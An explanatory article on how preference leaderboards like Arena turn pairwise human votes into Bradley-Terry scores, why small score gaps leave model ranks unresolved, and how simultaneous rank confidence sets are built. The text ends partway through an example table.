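# Statistical uncertainty and unresolved ranks in LLM leaderboards built from human preferences

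## How pairwise votes become a ranking

A preference leaderboard ranks large language models (LLMs) without an answer key, by asking people which of two answers to the same prompt they like better. A statistical formula turns many thousands of these judgements into one score per model, and the leaderboard sorts the models by score. Because the scores are estimated from a finite sample of judgements, the order is also an estimate, and two models of nearly equal strength can appear in the wrong order.

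The best-known leaderboard of this kind is Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. It began in spring 2023 as a project of LMSYS, a research group that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) traces to a collaboration of several universities, including UC Berkeley and Stanford. A company now runs Arena. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Wei-Lin Chiang and Ion Stoica founded it in 2025, according to Contrary Research, and in January 2026 the company announced that it had raised $150 million. It sells evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

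Those laboratories use the votes both before and after a release. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets a developer enter an unreleased model under an anonymous label and receive the results privately. In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) note that companies consult such leaderboards when they choose a model to deploy or build systems that route each prompt to one of several models. The leaderboards change quickly. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records new entries on 17 of the first 26 days of October 2026, across separate leaderboards for text, images, video, web development and other uses.

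### From a prompt to a recorded vote

When a visitor enters a prompt in Arena's Battle Mode, Arena draws two models and shows their answers side by side, labeled Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes four voting buttons, with two for choosing a winner, one for a tie and one labeled "both are bad". Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote. It draws a new pair for the next prompt, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, last updated in November 2026. Visitors can also choose two named models to compare, but those votes do not affect the leaderboard.

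*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the platform, explains that voters compare pairs of answers because it is easier for a large crowd to pick the better of two answers than to apply one marking scheme consistently. Voters write their own prompts so that the questions would resemble what people ask in ordinary use. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people on more than 50 models.

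From each vote, the ranking uses only which model was A, which was B, and the outcome. The basic example that comes with LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source package behind the current leaderboards, loads exactly those three columns and ignores the prompt.

Arena, not the visitor, chooses which models meet in a battle. Publicly available models usually have an equal chance of selection, though new and leading models get extra battles. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to join the leaderboard. Since 12 May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from a tenth of its ordinary one-model chat sessions, which it converts partway through into battles between two randomly sampled models. Arena found that these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one the visitor had been talking to, so it added terms to the fit to account for both effects.

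### The Bradley-Terry model

The obvious summary of such data, each model's share of votes won, depends on the opponents. A model that Arena pairs mostly with strong rivals will win less often than an equally good one with an easier schedule. The usual remedy comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who in 1952 published a model for ranking items from paired comparisons. It assigns each competitor $i$ one unknown number for its strength, the utility $\theta_i$, and makes the chance of a win depend only on the difference between two utilities:

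$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

When the two utilities are equal, the win probability is 50%, and it approaches 1 as $\theta_i$ increases relative to $\theta_j$. The review *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) includes an equivalent form, which uses positive strengths $\pi_i=e^{\theta_i}$ and a win probability of $\pi_i/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$. The odds of a win are then the ratio of the two strengths, so odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 2, and B beats C at 3 to 2, the model implies that A beats C at 9 to 4, or 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C.

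Arena originally used the online Elo system from chess, which adjusts two players' ratings after every game in proportion to the gap between the predicted and actual results. Recent games therefore count more than old ones, which suits chess players, whose skill changes, better than models with fixed weights. The ratings also varied considerably with the order of the votes, so the team began averaging them across 1,000 random orderings to make them more stable. In December 2023 it switched to Bradley-Terry. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the post announcing the change, states the method's assumption that each model's strength stays constant, so the order of the votes does not matter and one calculation can use the whole history. For the same reason, the team began to list dated versions of commercial models separately, since a company can change the model behind a name without notice.

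Nobody observes a utility directly. Maximum likelihood is the standard way to estimate the utilities from the votes: try a set of values, work out how probable the formula would have made the votes that people actually cast, and keep the set that makes those votes most probable. With $N$ votes, where vote $n$ compares models $i_n$ and $j_n$, and $y_n$ is 1 if $i_n$ wins and 0 if $j_n$ wins, the estimate is

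$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_{\theta}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[y_n\log p_n+(1-y_n)\log(1-p_n)\Big],\qquad p_n=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{i_n}-\theta_{j_n})}}$$

Taking logarithms turns the product of $N$ probabilities into a sum without changing where the maximum occurs. Maximizing this sum is the same as fitting a logistic regression.

At the maximum, the number of wins that the fitted utilities predict for each model, over the battles it fought, equals the number it won. Suppose three models have 100 votes on each pair, and A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each by 60–40. The first two results imply that A should beat C about 69% of the time, so no set of utilities can match all three. The fit predicts 56.7% for A against B and for B against C, and 63.3% for A against C. None of these equals the observed 60%, but A's predicted total over its 200 battles is 120, which is what it won. A model's estimated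 utility also depends on votes in which it took no part, because those votes move the estimates of its opponents.

The equation above counts every vote equally. Arena's fit also weights each vote by the inverse of the probability that the platform would draw that pair, so that frequently drawn pairs do not dominate. If the Bradley-Terry formula held exactly, the weights would not change what the fit converges to. But the formula is an approximation, so the result depends on the mix of opponents. Chiang and colleagues therefore define the target as the set of utilities that would fit best with unlimited votes spread evenly over all pairs. A "true" utility here means that best-fitting value, which exists whether or not people's preferences follow the formula.

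### Why only differences have meaning

Adding 5 to every model's utility leaves every difference unchanged, so the predicted probabilities and the likelihood also stay the same. In statistical terms, the data identify the differences between utilities but not their overall level, however many votes are collected.

To get a single answer, the analyst has to fix the level by convention. Chiang and colleagues set the first model's utility to 0. Avelar Menendez and colleagues require the utilities to sum to 0. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arena fixed the displayed score of an older open model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, at 1,114. These rules all give the same gaps between models and the same order.

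A score therefore means nothing on its own. LMArena's example fit, which names no reference model, gives its top model a score of 1,124. On 22 October 2026, the tenth-place model on the public text leaderboard had a score of 1,496. The gap between these scores does not measure a difference in quality, because the two fits have separate zero points. Outside Arena, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) rate the same kind of systems under several automated judges in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, and likewise warn that each judge's ratings form a separate scale.

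Fixing one level is enough only if a chain of comparisons connects every model to every other. If people have compared only A with B and C with D, raising the scores of C and D by the same amount changes no prediction for the pairs compared, so the data can't show whether A is better than C. The chain must also include results in both directions. If one group of models has won every vote against another, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between the groups grows, and no finite estimate exists. The same thing happens with a single new model that has won all of its first few battles. In an extension of its method, Arena adds a penalty on large coefficients, partly to guarantee a unique solution when votes are few. On the main leaderboard, the minimum of 1,000 votes makes such one-sided records unlikely, and the rule that every battle must include at least one publicly available model keeps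 unreleased models connected to the rest.

A chain of comparisons can connect two models and still be weak evidence of their relative rank. In 2023 LMSYS found a surprisingly large gap between the March version of GPT-4, which scored 1,201, and the June version, which scored 1,152. Arena had retired the March version when the June one arrived, so the March version had no direct comparisons with models that joined after July, and its rank relative to them depended entirely on shared opponents. LMSYS considered this as one of three possible explanations for the gap, along with a change in the voters and a real difference in quality. It put the March version back online to collect direct comparisons, and that version's results still held up after 1,000 new votes.

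### What happens to ties

Over a third of the votes in Chatbot Arena's data are ties, but the Bradley-Terry formula only allows a win for one side or the other. Arena's main treatment counts a tie as half a win and half a loss for each model, by setting $y_n=\tfrac12$ in the likelihood. Huang and colleagues describe the same rule in whole numbers, counting each decisive vote twice and each tie once as a win and once as a loss. A vote of "both are bad" counts as a tie. Arena has also suggested dropping all ties and fitting the model only to the decisive votes.

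Counting ties as half a win for each model gives different score gaps than dropping them. Suppose that in 1,000 votes A wins 400, B wins 300 and 300 are ties. If ties count as halves, A takes 550 of 1,000, or 55%, which is a lead of 35 points on Arena's scale. If ties are dropped, A takes 400 of 700, or 57.1%, which is a lead of 50 points. The model with more wins leads either way when there are only two, but the order can change in a fit with many models because some pairs tie more often than others.

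Counting a tie as half a win also changes the meaning of the fitted percentage, from the chance of an outright win to the chance of a win plus half the chance of a tie. The preferred term for this quantity on a University at Buffalo page about chess ratings is "points expectation", but writing about leaderboards commonly calls it "win probability". Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) challenge the whole practice by questioning whether a tie indicates that two models are equally strong. This issue doesn't arise for the newer votes from converted chat sessions, because Arena keeps only choices of A or B and discards sessions in which the visitor skips the vote.

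### Arena points

Arena does not publish utilities in the units of the formula. It stretches them onto a scale that resembles chess ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. For two models with scores $S_i$ and $S_j$,

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(S_i-S_j)/400}}$$

| Lead in points | Win probability of the leader |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
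| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

Arena has said that it multiplies the coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000, a purely cosmetic change. Its original fitting code works in powers of 10, whereas the earlier formula uses powers of $e$. The code enters the two models in each vote as plus and minus the natural logarithm of 10, rather than the textbook plus and minus 1, so a coefficient gap of 1 means odds of 10 to 1 before scaling. The table above follows the code. Applying Arena's rule to coefficients in the earlier formula's units would wrongly imply that a 400-point lead means odds of only 2.7 to 1, and a 100-point lead a 56% chance of winning.

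A 10-point lead on this scale predicts that if 1,000 people compare the two models, only about 514 will prefer the leader and 486 the other, counting a tie as half a vote for each.

### Scores, errors and ranks

If different people had visited, or the same people had asked different questions, the votes would have differed and so would the scores. The standard error of a score is the standard deviation it would show if the votes were collected many times, with a fresh sample each time. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that 95% of the ranges from those repetitions would contain the true value. For these scores, it runs from about 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above.

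Arena used to compute its intervals with the bootstrap, refitting the model to many random resamples of the votes. It now uses a direct formula, which LMArena says accounts for part of a thirtyfold speedup. Chiang and colleagues had already compared a formula of this type with the bootstrap in simulations. They chose the formula, known as the "sandwich" estimate of variance, because it gave narrower intervals when there were many votes. This estimate remains valid in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry model is only approximately right.

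LMArena's example fit to a public dataset of about 140,000 votes produces the following top five. The standard errors are the square roots of the variances in its output.

| Raw rank | Model | Score | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1124.1 | 3.3 | 1117.6 to 1130.5 |
| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March preview) | 1097.9 | 8.1 | 1082.0 to 1113.8 |
| 3 | Grok 4 | 1093.3 | 7.6 | 1078.4 to 1108.3 |
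| 4 | o3 | 1079.4 | 3.3 | 1072.9 to 1085.9 |
| 5 | ChatGPT-4o (March 2025) | 1078.1 | 3.5 | 1071.3 to 1084.9 |

This example uses old models, but the current leaderboard has the same form. On 22 October 2026, its tenth-placed model, Muse Spark 1.3 (Max), scored 1495.6 on 20,506 votes, with an interval from 1490.2 to 1500.9, according to LLM Reference, a site that keeps copies of Arena's published data. That interval corresponds to a standard error of 2.7 points.

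Two different things go by the name of rank. A model's true rank is one plus the number of models whose utility is higher:

$$r_i = 1+\#\{\,j:\theta_j>\theta_i\,\}$$

If two models share the highest utility, both have true rank 1. The true rank is unknown because the utilities are unknown. A model's raw rank is its position when models are sorted by score, with no allowance for error. Arena gives every model a unique raw rank and describes the resulting order as its best current estimate of the true order. It also shows a rank spread next to each raw rank, which is a range of positions calculated from the scores' confidence intervals.

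Sorting models by score discards the size of the gaps between them. In the example, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads the second-place model by 26 points. The fourth-place model, o3, is also one rank ahead of the next model, but its lead is only 1.25 points, which corresponds to a predicted win probability of 50.2%. The fourth- and fifth-place scores each have a standard error of more than 3 points.

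## Why a small gap in scores can put two models in the wrong order

A model's score changes gradually as votes come in, but its rank can only change by whole places. Suppose one model's utility rises slowly while all the others stay fixed. Its true rank stays the same until its utility passes that of the next model up, and then improves by one place. A graph of its rank against its utility is therefore a staircase, with each step as wide as the gap between two neighbouring models.

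A model's true rank depends on how many models have higher utilities. *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (Hall and Miller, 2009) expresses that count as a sum of zeros and ones, with one term for each competitor. A term changes only when the difference between the two models' utilities changes sign. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five categories whose true shares are 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, so their ranks are 1, 4, 4, 2 and 2. If one of the categories at 0.2 took any amount from the category at 0.4, however small, the other category at 0.2 would drop to rank 3 even though its own share had not changed.

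Statisticians usually estimate how an error in one quantity affects another by multiplying the error by the slope of the curve that connects them. This works for converting a score gap into a win probability, but it fails for ranks. A model's rank stays the same as its score changes, then jumps when the score passes another model's, so the slope is zero between jumps and undefined at them. Avelar Menendez and colleagues call ranks "non smooth functionals" of the utilities for this reason. The same error in a score can move a model several places or none, depending on how close the other models' scores are.

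Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, fitted the Bradley-Terry model to the public dataset of about 140,000 votes that LMArena uses in its example, but kept only the 45 models with more than 2,000 battles each. In their results Gemini 2.5 Pro is 44 points clear of the field, so it would stay first if its score fell by 10 points. If OpenAI's o3, in second place, lost 10 points, it would drop to sixth. (In LMArena's fit o3 was fourth. The two models that stood between it and Gemini 2.5 Pro there are not among the 45.)

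### The error in a gap

Whether two models appear in the right order depends on the sign of one number, the difference between their scores. The variance of that difference, which is the square of its standard error, is

$$\operatorname{Var}(S_i-S_j)=\operatorname{Var}(S_i)+\operatorname{Var}(S_j)-2\operatorname{Cov}(S_i,S_j)$$

The covariance in the last term measures how much the two errors vary together. It is positive if samples that overrate one model tend to overrate the other too. These shared errors cancel in the difference between the scores, which is why the formula subtracts the covariance.

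The size of the covariance depends partly on where the analyst puts the zero of the scale. Suppose a fit has only two models, A and B, and the gap between their scores has a standard error of 5 points. If the analyst fixes B at 1,000, B's score has no error and A's has a standard error of 5. If the analyst instead makes the two scores average 1,000, each has a standard error of 2.5, and the errors are exactly opposite. The formula gives 5 for the gap both times. Someone who left out the covariance would still get 5 in the first case, but 3.5 in the second. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) argues that a confidence interval for a single score is ill-posed, since the votes identify only differences between scores.

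Leaderboards usually publish an interval for each score but no covariances, so a reader who wants the standard error of a gap has to leave out the covariance term. How much this matters depends on the convention used to anchor the scores. Suppose 45 models of similar strength have all met equally often. If the scores are centred on a common average, leaving out the covariance makes the standard error of a gap about 1% too small. If one model serves as a fixed reference, its error enters every other score, and leaving out the covariance makes the standard error about 41% too large. The 45 scores in Neuhof and Benjamini's table average 1,000.00, so they are centred and leaving out the covariance should be fairly safe there, though real pairings are less even than this calculation assumes.

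### How often a sample reverses two models

Let $\Delta$ be the true gap between two models, in points, and $\sigma$ the standard error of the estimated gap. With many votes the estimate approximately follows a normal distribution centred on $\Delta$. The sample puts the weaker model ahead whenever the estimate falls below zero, which happens with probability

$$P(\text{reversal})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

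where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. If the true gap is zero, the order is a coin toss. A gap of one standard error gives a 16% chance of reversal, and a gap of 1.96 standard errors gives 2.5%.

The second and third models in Neuhof and Benjamini's table show how this works out on real votes.

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
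| o3 | 1082.69 | 1076.17 to 1089.22 | 3.33 |
| ChatGPT-4o (March 2025) | 1081.35 | 1074.47 to 1088.23 | 3.51 |

o3 leads ChatGPT-4o by 1.34 points, a win rate of 50.2%. Dividing half the width of each model's interval by 1.96 gives standard errors of 3.33 and 3.51 points. If we ignore the covariance between the two scores, the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{3.33^2+3.51^2}\approx 4.8$ points, so the gap is only 0.28 standard errors. If 1.34 points were the true gap, a fresh sample of the same size would put ChatGPT-4o ahead about 39% of the time. The output of LMArena's own fit, which includes more models, gives nearly the same result: a gap of 1.25 points, a standard error of 4.8 and a reversal probability of 40%.

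The 39% is how often new samples would reverse the order if the true gap were 1.34 points. It equals the probability that ChatGPT-4o is the better model only if every possible gap is treated as equally plausible beforehand. Under that assumption, o3 is the better guess, which fits Arena's description of the raw order as its best estimate, but the odds are only about 3 to 2.

A 95% interval for the difference runs from about 8 points in ChatGPT-4o's favour to 11 points in o3's, or from a 48.8% to a 51.6% win rate for o3. Because the interval includes leads for both models, their order is unresolved. They may still differ in quality, since the interval also includes leads several times larger than the one observed. More generally, according to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026), human evaluations that find no difference often had too few votes to detect one.

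More votes would narrow the interval only slowly. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many. For a gap of 1.34 points to equal 1.96 standard errors, the standard error would have to fall from 4.8 points to 0.68, about a seventh of its present size, which takes about 50 times as many votes. If the mix of pairings stayed the same, the dataset would have to grow from 140,000 votes to about 7 million to separate two models that people prefer almost equally often.

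### How many votes a small lead needs

The simplest case is a direct contest. Suppose $n$ people compare A with B, everyone picks a winner, and the two models are nearly equal. The share of votes that A wins then has a standard error of about $1/(2\sqrt n)$. A share $p$ corresponds to a lead of $400\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$ points, and near $p=\tfrac12$ this curve has a slope of $1600/\ln 10\approx 695$, or about 7 points for each percentage point of the vote. Multiplying the two gives the standard error of the lead in points:

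$$\sigma\approx 695\times\frac{1}{2\sqrt n}\approx\frac{347}{\sqrt n}$$

A lead of $g$ points therefore equals 1.96 standard errors when $n\approx(681/g)^2$. A lead one tenth the size requires a hundred times as many votes to reach that threshold.

Reaching 1.96 standard errors is not enough for reliable detection. If the true lead is exactly that large, the estimate falls short of the threshold in half of all samples. Lee uses the standard formula for a study that must find a real difference with a chosen probability, called its power:

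$$n\approx\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{4\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the leader's win rate minus one half, $\alpha$ is the accepted rate of false alarms, $1-\beta$ is the power, and $z_q$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $q$. With $\alpha=0.05$, reaching 80% power takes about twice as many votes as the simple threshold, and reaching 90% takes 2.7 times as many, or $2.63/\delta^2$.

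| True lead in points | Leader's win rate | Votes for the lead to equal 1.96 standard errors | Votes for 80% power | Votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57.1% | 190 | 380 | 510 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 1,160 | 2,370 | 3,170 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,600 | 9,500 | 12,700 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 18,500 | 37,900 | 50,700 |
| 1 | 50.1% | 464,000 | 947,000 | 1,268,000 |

These figures are for one pair chosen in advance. Someone who checks many pairs at once needs a stricter threshold than 1.96, which raises the counts again.

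Lee examined 34 pairs of models, each with at least 200 decisive votes on Arena. Half of the pairs had win-rate margins above 32 percentage points, and a margin of that size takes only about 26 votes to detect with 90% power. Six pairs, which Lee classes as near-ties, had margins of 10 percentage points or less. Their median margin was 7.2 percentage points, which is equivalent to a 50-point lead on Arena's rating scale and takes about 500 votes to detect at the same power. Models next to each other on a leaderboard are often within 5 rating points, so the pairs that readers most want to separate are much harder to separate than Lee's near-ties.

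Lee suggests a small pilot study to check whether a comparison is feasible, and gives an example in which 50 votes produce a win rate of 56%, implying that about 731 votes are needed. But with 50 votes, the standard error is 49 rating points, which is larger than the estimated lead of 42. A pilot this small can reveal a lopsided contest but can't reliably distinguish a 40-point lead from a 5-point one, which requires 64 times as many votes.

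All these counts assume that votes are independent. Lee allowed for correlation between votes on the same prompt and found almost no change in the standard errors. This is only mildly reassuring, because Arena's visitors write their own prompts and seldom repeat one, so there was little such correlation to find.

#### Votes against other models

On a leaderboard, votes against shared opponents also help measure the gap between two models. When every model has $N$ votes spread evenly over many opponents of similar strength, the standard error of the gap between any two models is about $347\sqrt{2/N}$.

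Chiang and colleagues reported an average of 8,000 votes per model in January 2024. If those votes were spread evenly over some 50 opponents, each pair would have about 160 direct votes, which on their own give a standard error of 27 points. Fitting all the votes together reduces the standard error to 5.5 points. A vote against a third model adds less precision than a direct one, so the 16,000 votes involving A or B measure the gap between them only as precisely as 4,000 direct votes would. A vote against an opponent 400 points away carries about a third of the information of a vote between equals, which is one reason Arena gave more of its battles to closely matched pairs.

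Even with this help, an average model in early 2024 needed to lead another by about 11 points for the gap to reach 1.96 standard errors. The current leaderboard is only a little more precise. The tenth-placed text model in October 2026 had a standard error of 2.7 points, and two models with that standard error would need to be about 7.5 points apart to reach the same threshold.

#### Ties

Separating two nearly equal models takes the same total number of votes, ties included, whether ties count as half a win or are dropped. Ameli and colleagues counted 20.4% ties among 1.37 million Arena votes up to September 2024, compared with one in three in other Arena data. A tie that counts as half a win lies exactly in the middle of the range, so it adds almost no scatter. With a fifth of votes tied, a 10-point lead reaches 1.96 standard errors at about 3,700 votes, instead of 4,600 with no ties. But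 counting ties this way also shrinks the lead, whereas dropping them, as Lee does, leaves a larger lead and fewer votes to measure it, and for nearly equal models these effects cancel.

### Why crowding makes errors likely

A leaderboard has many pairs of models, and any of them can appear in the wrong order. Suppose ten models are spaced exactly 5 points apart, and every gap has a standard error of 4.8 points, as with o3 and ChatGPT-4o. Any two neighbours then have an 85% chance of appearing in the right order. If we pair first with second, third with fourth, and so on, the five pairs share no models. If the errors of the scores are also independent, the chance that all five pairs come out right is $0.85^5$, or about 45%, so at least one is more likely than not to be reversed. Over all 45 possible pairs, the average number of reversals is about 1.5.

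Real scores can be closer together than that. In Neuhof and Benjamini's results, the models ranked second to eighth lie within 19 points. If their estimated scores were exactly right, a new sample would be more likely to put each of the 21 pairs in the right order than the wrong one. But it would still reverse about three pairs on average, and the chance of at least one reversal would be above 70%. These figures are probably too low, because sampling error tends to make the estimated gaps within such a group larger than the true ones.

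Hall and Miller describe the general pattern with a theorem about large samples with independent errors. A model's position in the sample is one, plus the number of competitors that are clearly better, plus a random number of near-tied competitors whose estimates land above its own. Competitors that are clearly better or clearly worse add no uncertainty. The borderline for a near-tie is a gap proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the sample size, so it shrinks at the same rate as the standard error. More votes therefore reduce the number of near-ties, except among models that are exactly equal. If seven models had identical utilities and equally precise scores, all 5,040 possible orders would be equally likely, however many votes were collected.

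An error in a model's score moves it more places where scores are closer together. In the same 45-model table, eleven models ranked around the middle teens lie within 22 points, or roughly one every 2 points. An error of 5 points there moves a model about two places. When scores are crowded near a cut-off, such as the one for a list of the ten best models, a tiny change can move a model across it. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) warns that small gaps near such a boundary may be only sampling noise, especially in narrow task categories where comparisons are few or uneven.

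A developer can also crowd the leaderboard on purpose by entering several near-copies of one model. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under some conditions, this improves the rank of the developer's best entry. Each copy's score has its own sampling error, and the developer benefits from the luckiest copy. If five identical models each have a standard error of 3.5 points, the highest of their scores is on average 4 points above the true value. Where models are spaced 2 points apart, that raises the top copy by about two places.

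## How a confidence set for a rank is built

A rank confidence set gives a model a range of positions, such as second to fifth, instead of a single position. Statisticians build the range to contain the model's true rank with a stated probability, usually 95%.

The idea comes from public league tables of schools and hospitals. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (Chandra and Xie, 2025) begins its history of the subject with 1996 work by Harvey Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter, who argued that such tables should show how uncertain each institution's rank is. They simulated the institutions' scores many times and recorded each one's rank every time. This method becomes unreliable when competitors are nearly equal.

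*Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) avoids that problem by working with the gaps between scores and deriving the ranks from them only at the end. The paper ranks areas of the United States by children's chances of moving up the income scale, and countries by their pupils' test results. The method needs only estimated scores and the standard errors of the gaps between them. Avelar Menendez and colleagues have adapted it to language models.

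### Intervals for all the gaps at once

A model's true rank depends only on which other models have higher utilities, so the first step is to compute a confidence interval for the difference between each pair of models' scores. Four models form six pairs, and 45 models form 990.

The usual interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, is too narrow here because each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true gap. If four models were exactly equal and their scores equally precise, at least one of the six intervals would have a 20% chance of excluding zero and making one model look better than another. With 45 equal models, about 50 of the 990 intervals would exclude zero on average.

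The intervals therefore have to be wide enough that all of them are right together in 95% of samples. Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the true gap between models $i$ and $j$ in points, and $\sigma_{ij}$ the standard error of the estimated gap $S_i-S_j$. The width depends on the largest error among all the pairs, measured in standard errors:

$$T=\max_{i<j}\frac{\left|(S_i-S_j)-\Delta_{ij}\right|}{\sigma_{ij}}$$

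The critical value $c$ is the number that $T$ does not exceed in 95% of samples. Each gap then has the interval

$$(S_i-S_j)\pm c\,\sigma_{ij}$$

Every interval contains its true gap exactly when $T$ is at most $c$, meaning that no estimated gap is more than $c$ standard errors from the true gap.

Nobody can calculate $T$ from the votes, because it depends on the true gaps. But its distribution depends only on the errors in the scores, which are approximately normal in large samples. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), whose paper *csranks* describes a software package for these methods, find $c$ by simulation. Many times over, they draw a random error for every score, using the estimated variances and covariances, and record the largest standardized difference between any two errors. They then set $c$ to the value that 95% of these maximums do not exceed.

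If the scores are equally precise, no simulation is needed. Statisticians can look up the critical value in tables, which have existed since John Tukey's work on comparing several averages in the 1950s. The value is 2.57 for four models and 3.94 for 45. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) notes that with equally precise scores, the chance that all the intervals are right is exactly 95%.

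A simpler method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% allowance for error equally among the comparisons. It gives 2.64 for four models and 4.05 for 45. These values are slightly larger because the correction ignores the overlap between comparisons. If A's score is too high by chance, its leads over B, C and D are all too large, so these errors tend to occur in the same samples.

A pair is resolved if its interval excludes zero, and unresolved if its interval contains zero.

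### Counting the models above and below

The second step needs no further statistics. For model $i$, let $B_i$ be the number of models resolved as better and $W_i$ the number resolved as worse. With $M$ models in all, the rank confidence set is

$$R_i=\{\,1+B_i,\ \dots,\ M-W_i\,\}$$

A model's confidence set contains every rank from 1 to $M$ if none of its pairs are resolved, and a single rank if all of them are.

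Suppose every interval contains its true gap. When an interval lies entirely on one side of zero, the true gap is on that side too, so every resolved pair is in the right order. The $B_i$ models resolved as better than model $i$ therefore have higher utilities, so its true rank is at least $1+B_i$. The $W_i$ models resolved as worse have lower utilities, which leaves at most $M-1-W_i$ models that could be above it, so its true rank is at most $M-W_i$. This reasoning applies to every model at once, so all the rank sets contain the true ranks whenever all the intervals contain their true gaps, which happens in at least 95% of samples.

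The rank sets can also be right when an interval is wrong. If the true gap is 20 points and the interval runs from 22 to 48, the interval misses the true gap but still puts the two models in the right order. Rank sets therefore usually contain the true ranks more often than the stated 95%. Mogstad and colleagues show that when all the utilities are different, the probability approaches 100% as the sample grows. It falls to 95% only when all competitors are exactly equal. In their simulations, the sets contained all or nearly all positions when all competitors were tied, and were very small when there were no ties.

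The guarantee holds even when models are nearly tied, because the method never has to estimate how a rank varies from sample to sample. Two nearly equal models remain unresolved until there are enough votes to separate them. The guarantee also holds for exact ties, even under a convention that assigns ranks 1 and 2 to two models tied for first, instead of rank 1 to both. Whenever all the intervals contain their true values, a tied pair is unresolved, so both models' sets include both positions.

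### Four models

Suppose models A, B, C and D have scores of 1500, 1492, 1484 and 1450, and the gap between any two has a standard error of 5 points. The critical value for four equally precise scores is 2.57, so only gaps larger than 12.8 points are resolved.

| Pair | Gap | Simultaneous 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 8 | −4.8 to 20.8 | unresolved |
| B–C | 8 | −4.8 to 20.8 | unresolved |
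| A–C | 16 | 3.2 to 28.8 | A is better |
| C–D | 34 | 21.2 to 46.8 | C is better |
| B–D | 42 | 29.2 to 54.8 | B is better |
| A–D | 50 | 37.2 to 62.8 | A is better |

Counting the resolved pairs gives the rank sets.

| Model | Resolved as better | Resolved as worse | Rank confidence set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | C, D | {1, 2} |
| B | none | D | {1, 2, 3} |
| C | A | D | {2, 3} |
| D | A, B, C | none | {4} |

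The pairs A–B and B–C are unresolved, but A–C is resolved because the two 8-point gaps add up to 16 points, while its standard error is still only 5. Unlike equality, being unresolved is therefore not transitive, and these models cannot be sorted into tiers of equals. B would have to share a tier with both A and C, which cannot share a tier with each other.

Resolved comparisons are transitive. If the intervals put A above C and C above D, they must also put A above D, because the standard error of a sum of two gaps is never larger than the sum of their standard errors. The resolved pairs therefore form a partial order, which orders some pairs and leaves others unresolved. In this example, A is above C, and A, B and C are all above D. Three of the 24 ways to arrange four models are compatible with this partial order: A, B, C, D; B, A, C, D; and A, C, B, D.

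The rank sets of A and C both include second place, even though their order is resolved. Overlapping rank sets therefore don't always mean that the order is unresolved. In this case, a careful reader could still work out the order from the sets, since C could at best share second place with A.

In other cases the sets lose the information completely. Suppose the scores were 1500, 1495, 1490 and 1485, with the same standard errors. Only the pair A and D, with a gap of 15 points, would be resolved. A's set would be 1 to 3, D's would be 2 to 4, and B's and C's would each be 1 to 4. The order B, D, A, C fits all four sets, but it puts D above A, which the interval for that pair rules out. A list of the resolved pairs would show that A ranks above D, but the rank sets alone would not.

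#### Intervals for scores instead of gaps

A 2020 method by Klein and co-authors puts simultaneous intervals around the individual scores and counts a pair as resolved only if the two intervals do not overlap. The rank sets are valid but often larger than necessary. If the errors in the four scores above are independent, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and two scores must differ by about 17.6 points to be resolved. The pair A–C would then be unresolved, and A, B and C would all have the set {1, 2, 3}. In simulations by Mogstad and colleagues, this method usually gave much larger sets than theirs.

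### The effect of one poorly measured competitor

The four scores in the example are equally precise, but on a real leaderboard a new model may have far fewer votes than an established one. Mogstad and colleagues illustrate the effect of unequal precision with five American commuting zones, which are groups of counties that share a labour market. The estimate of upward mobility for one zone, Jordan, is much less precise than those for the other four.

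| Commuting zone | Estimated mobility | Standard error | Simultaneous 95% set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linton | 0.608 | 0.014 | {1} |
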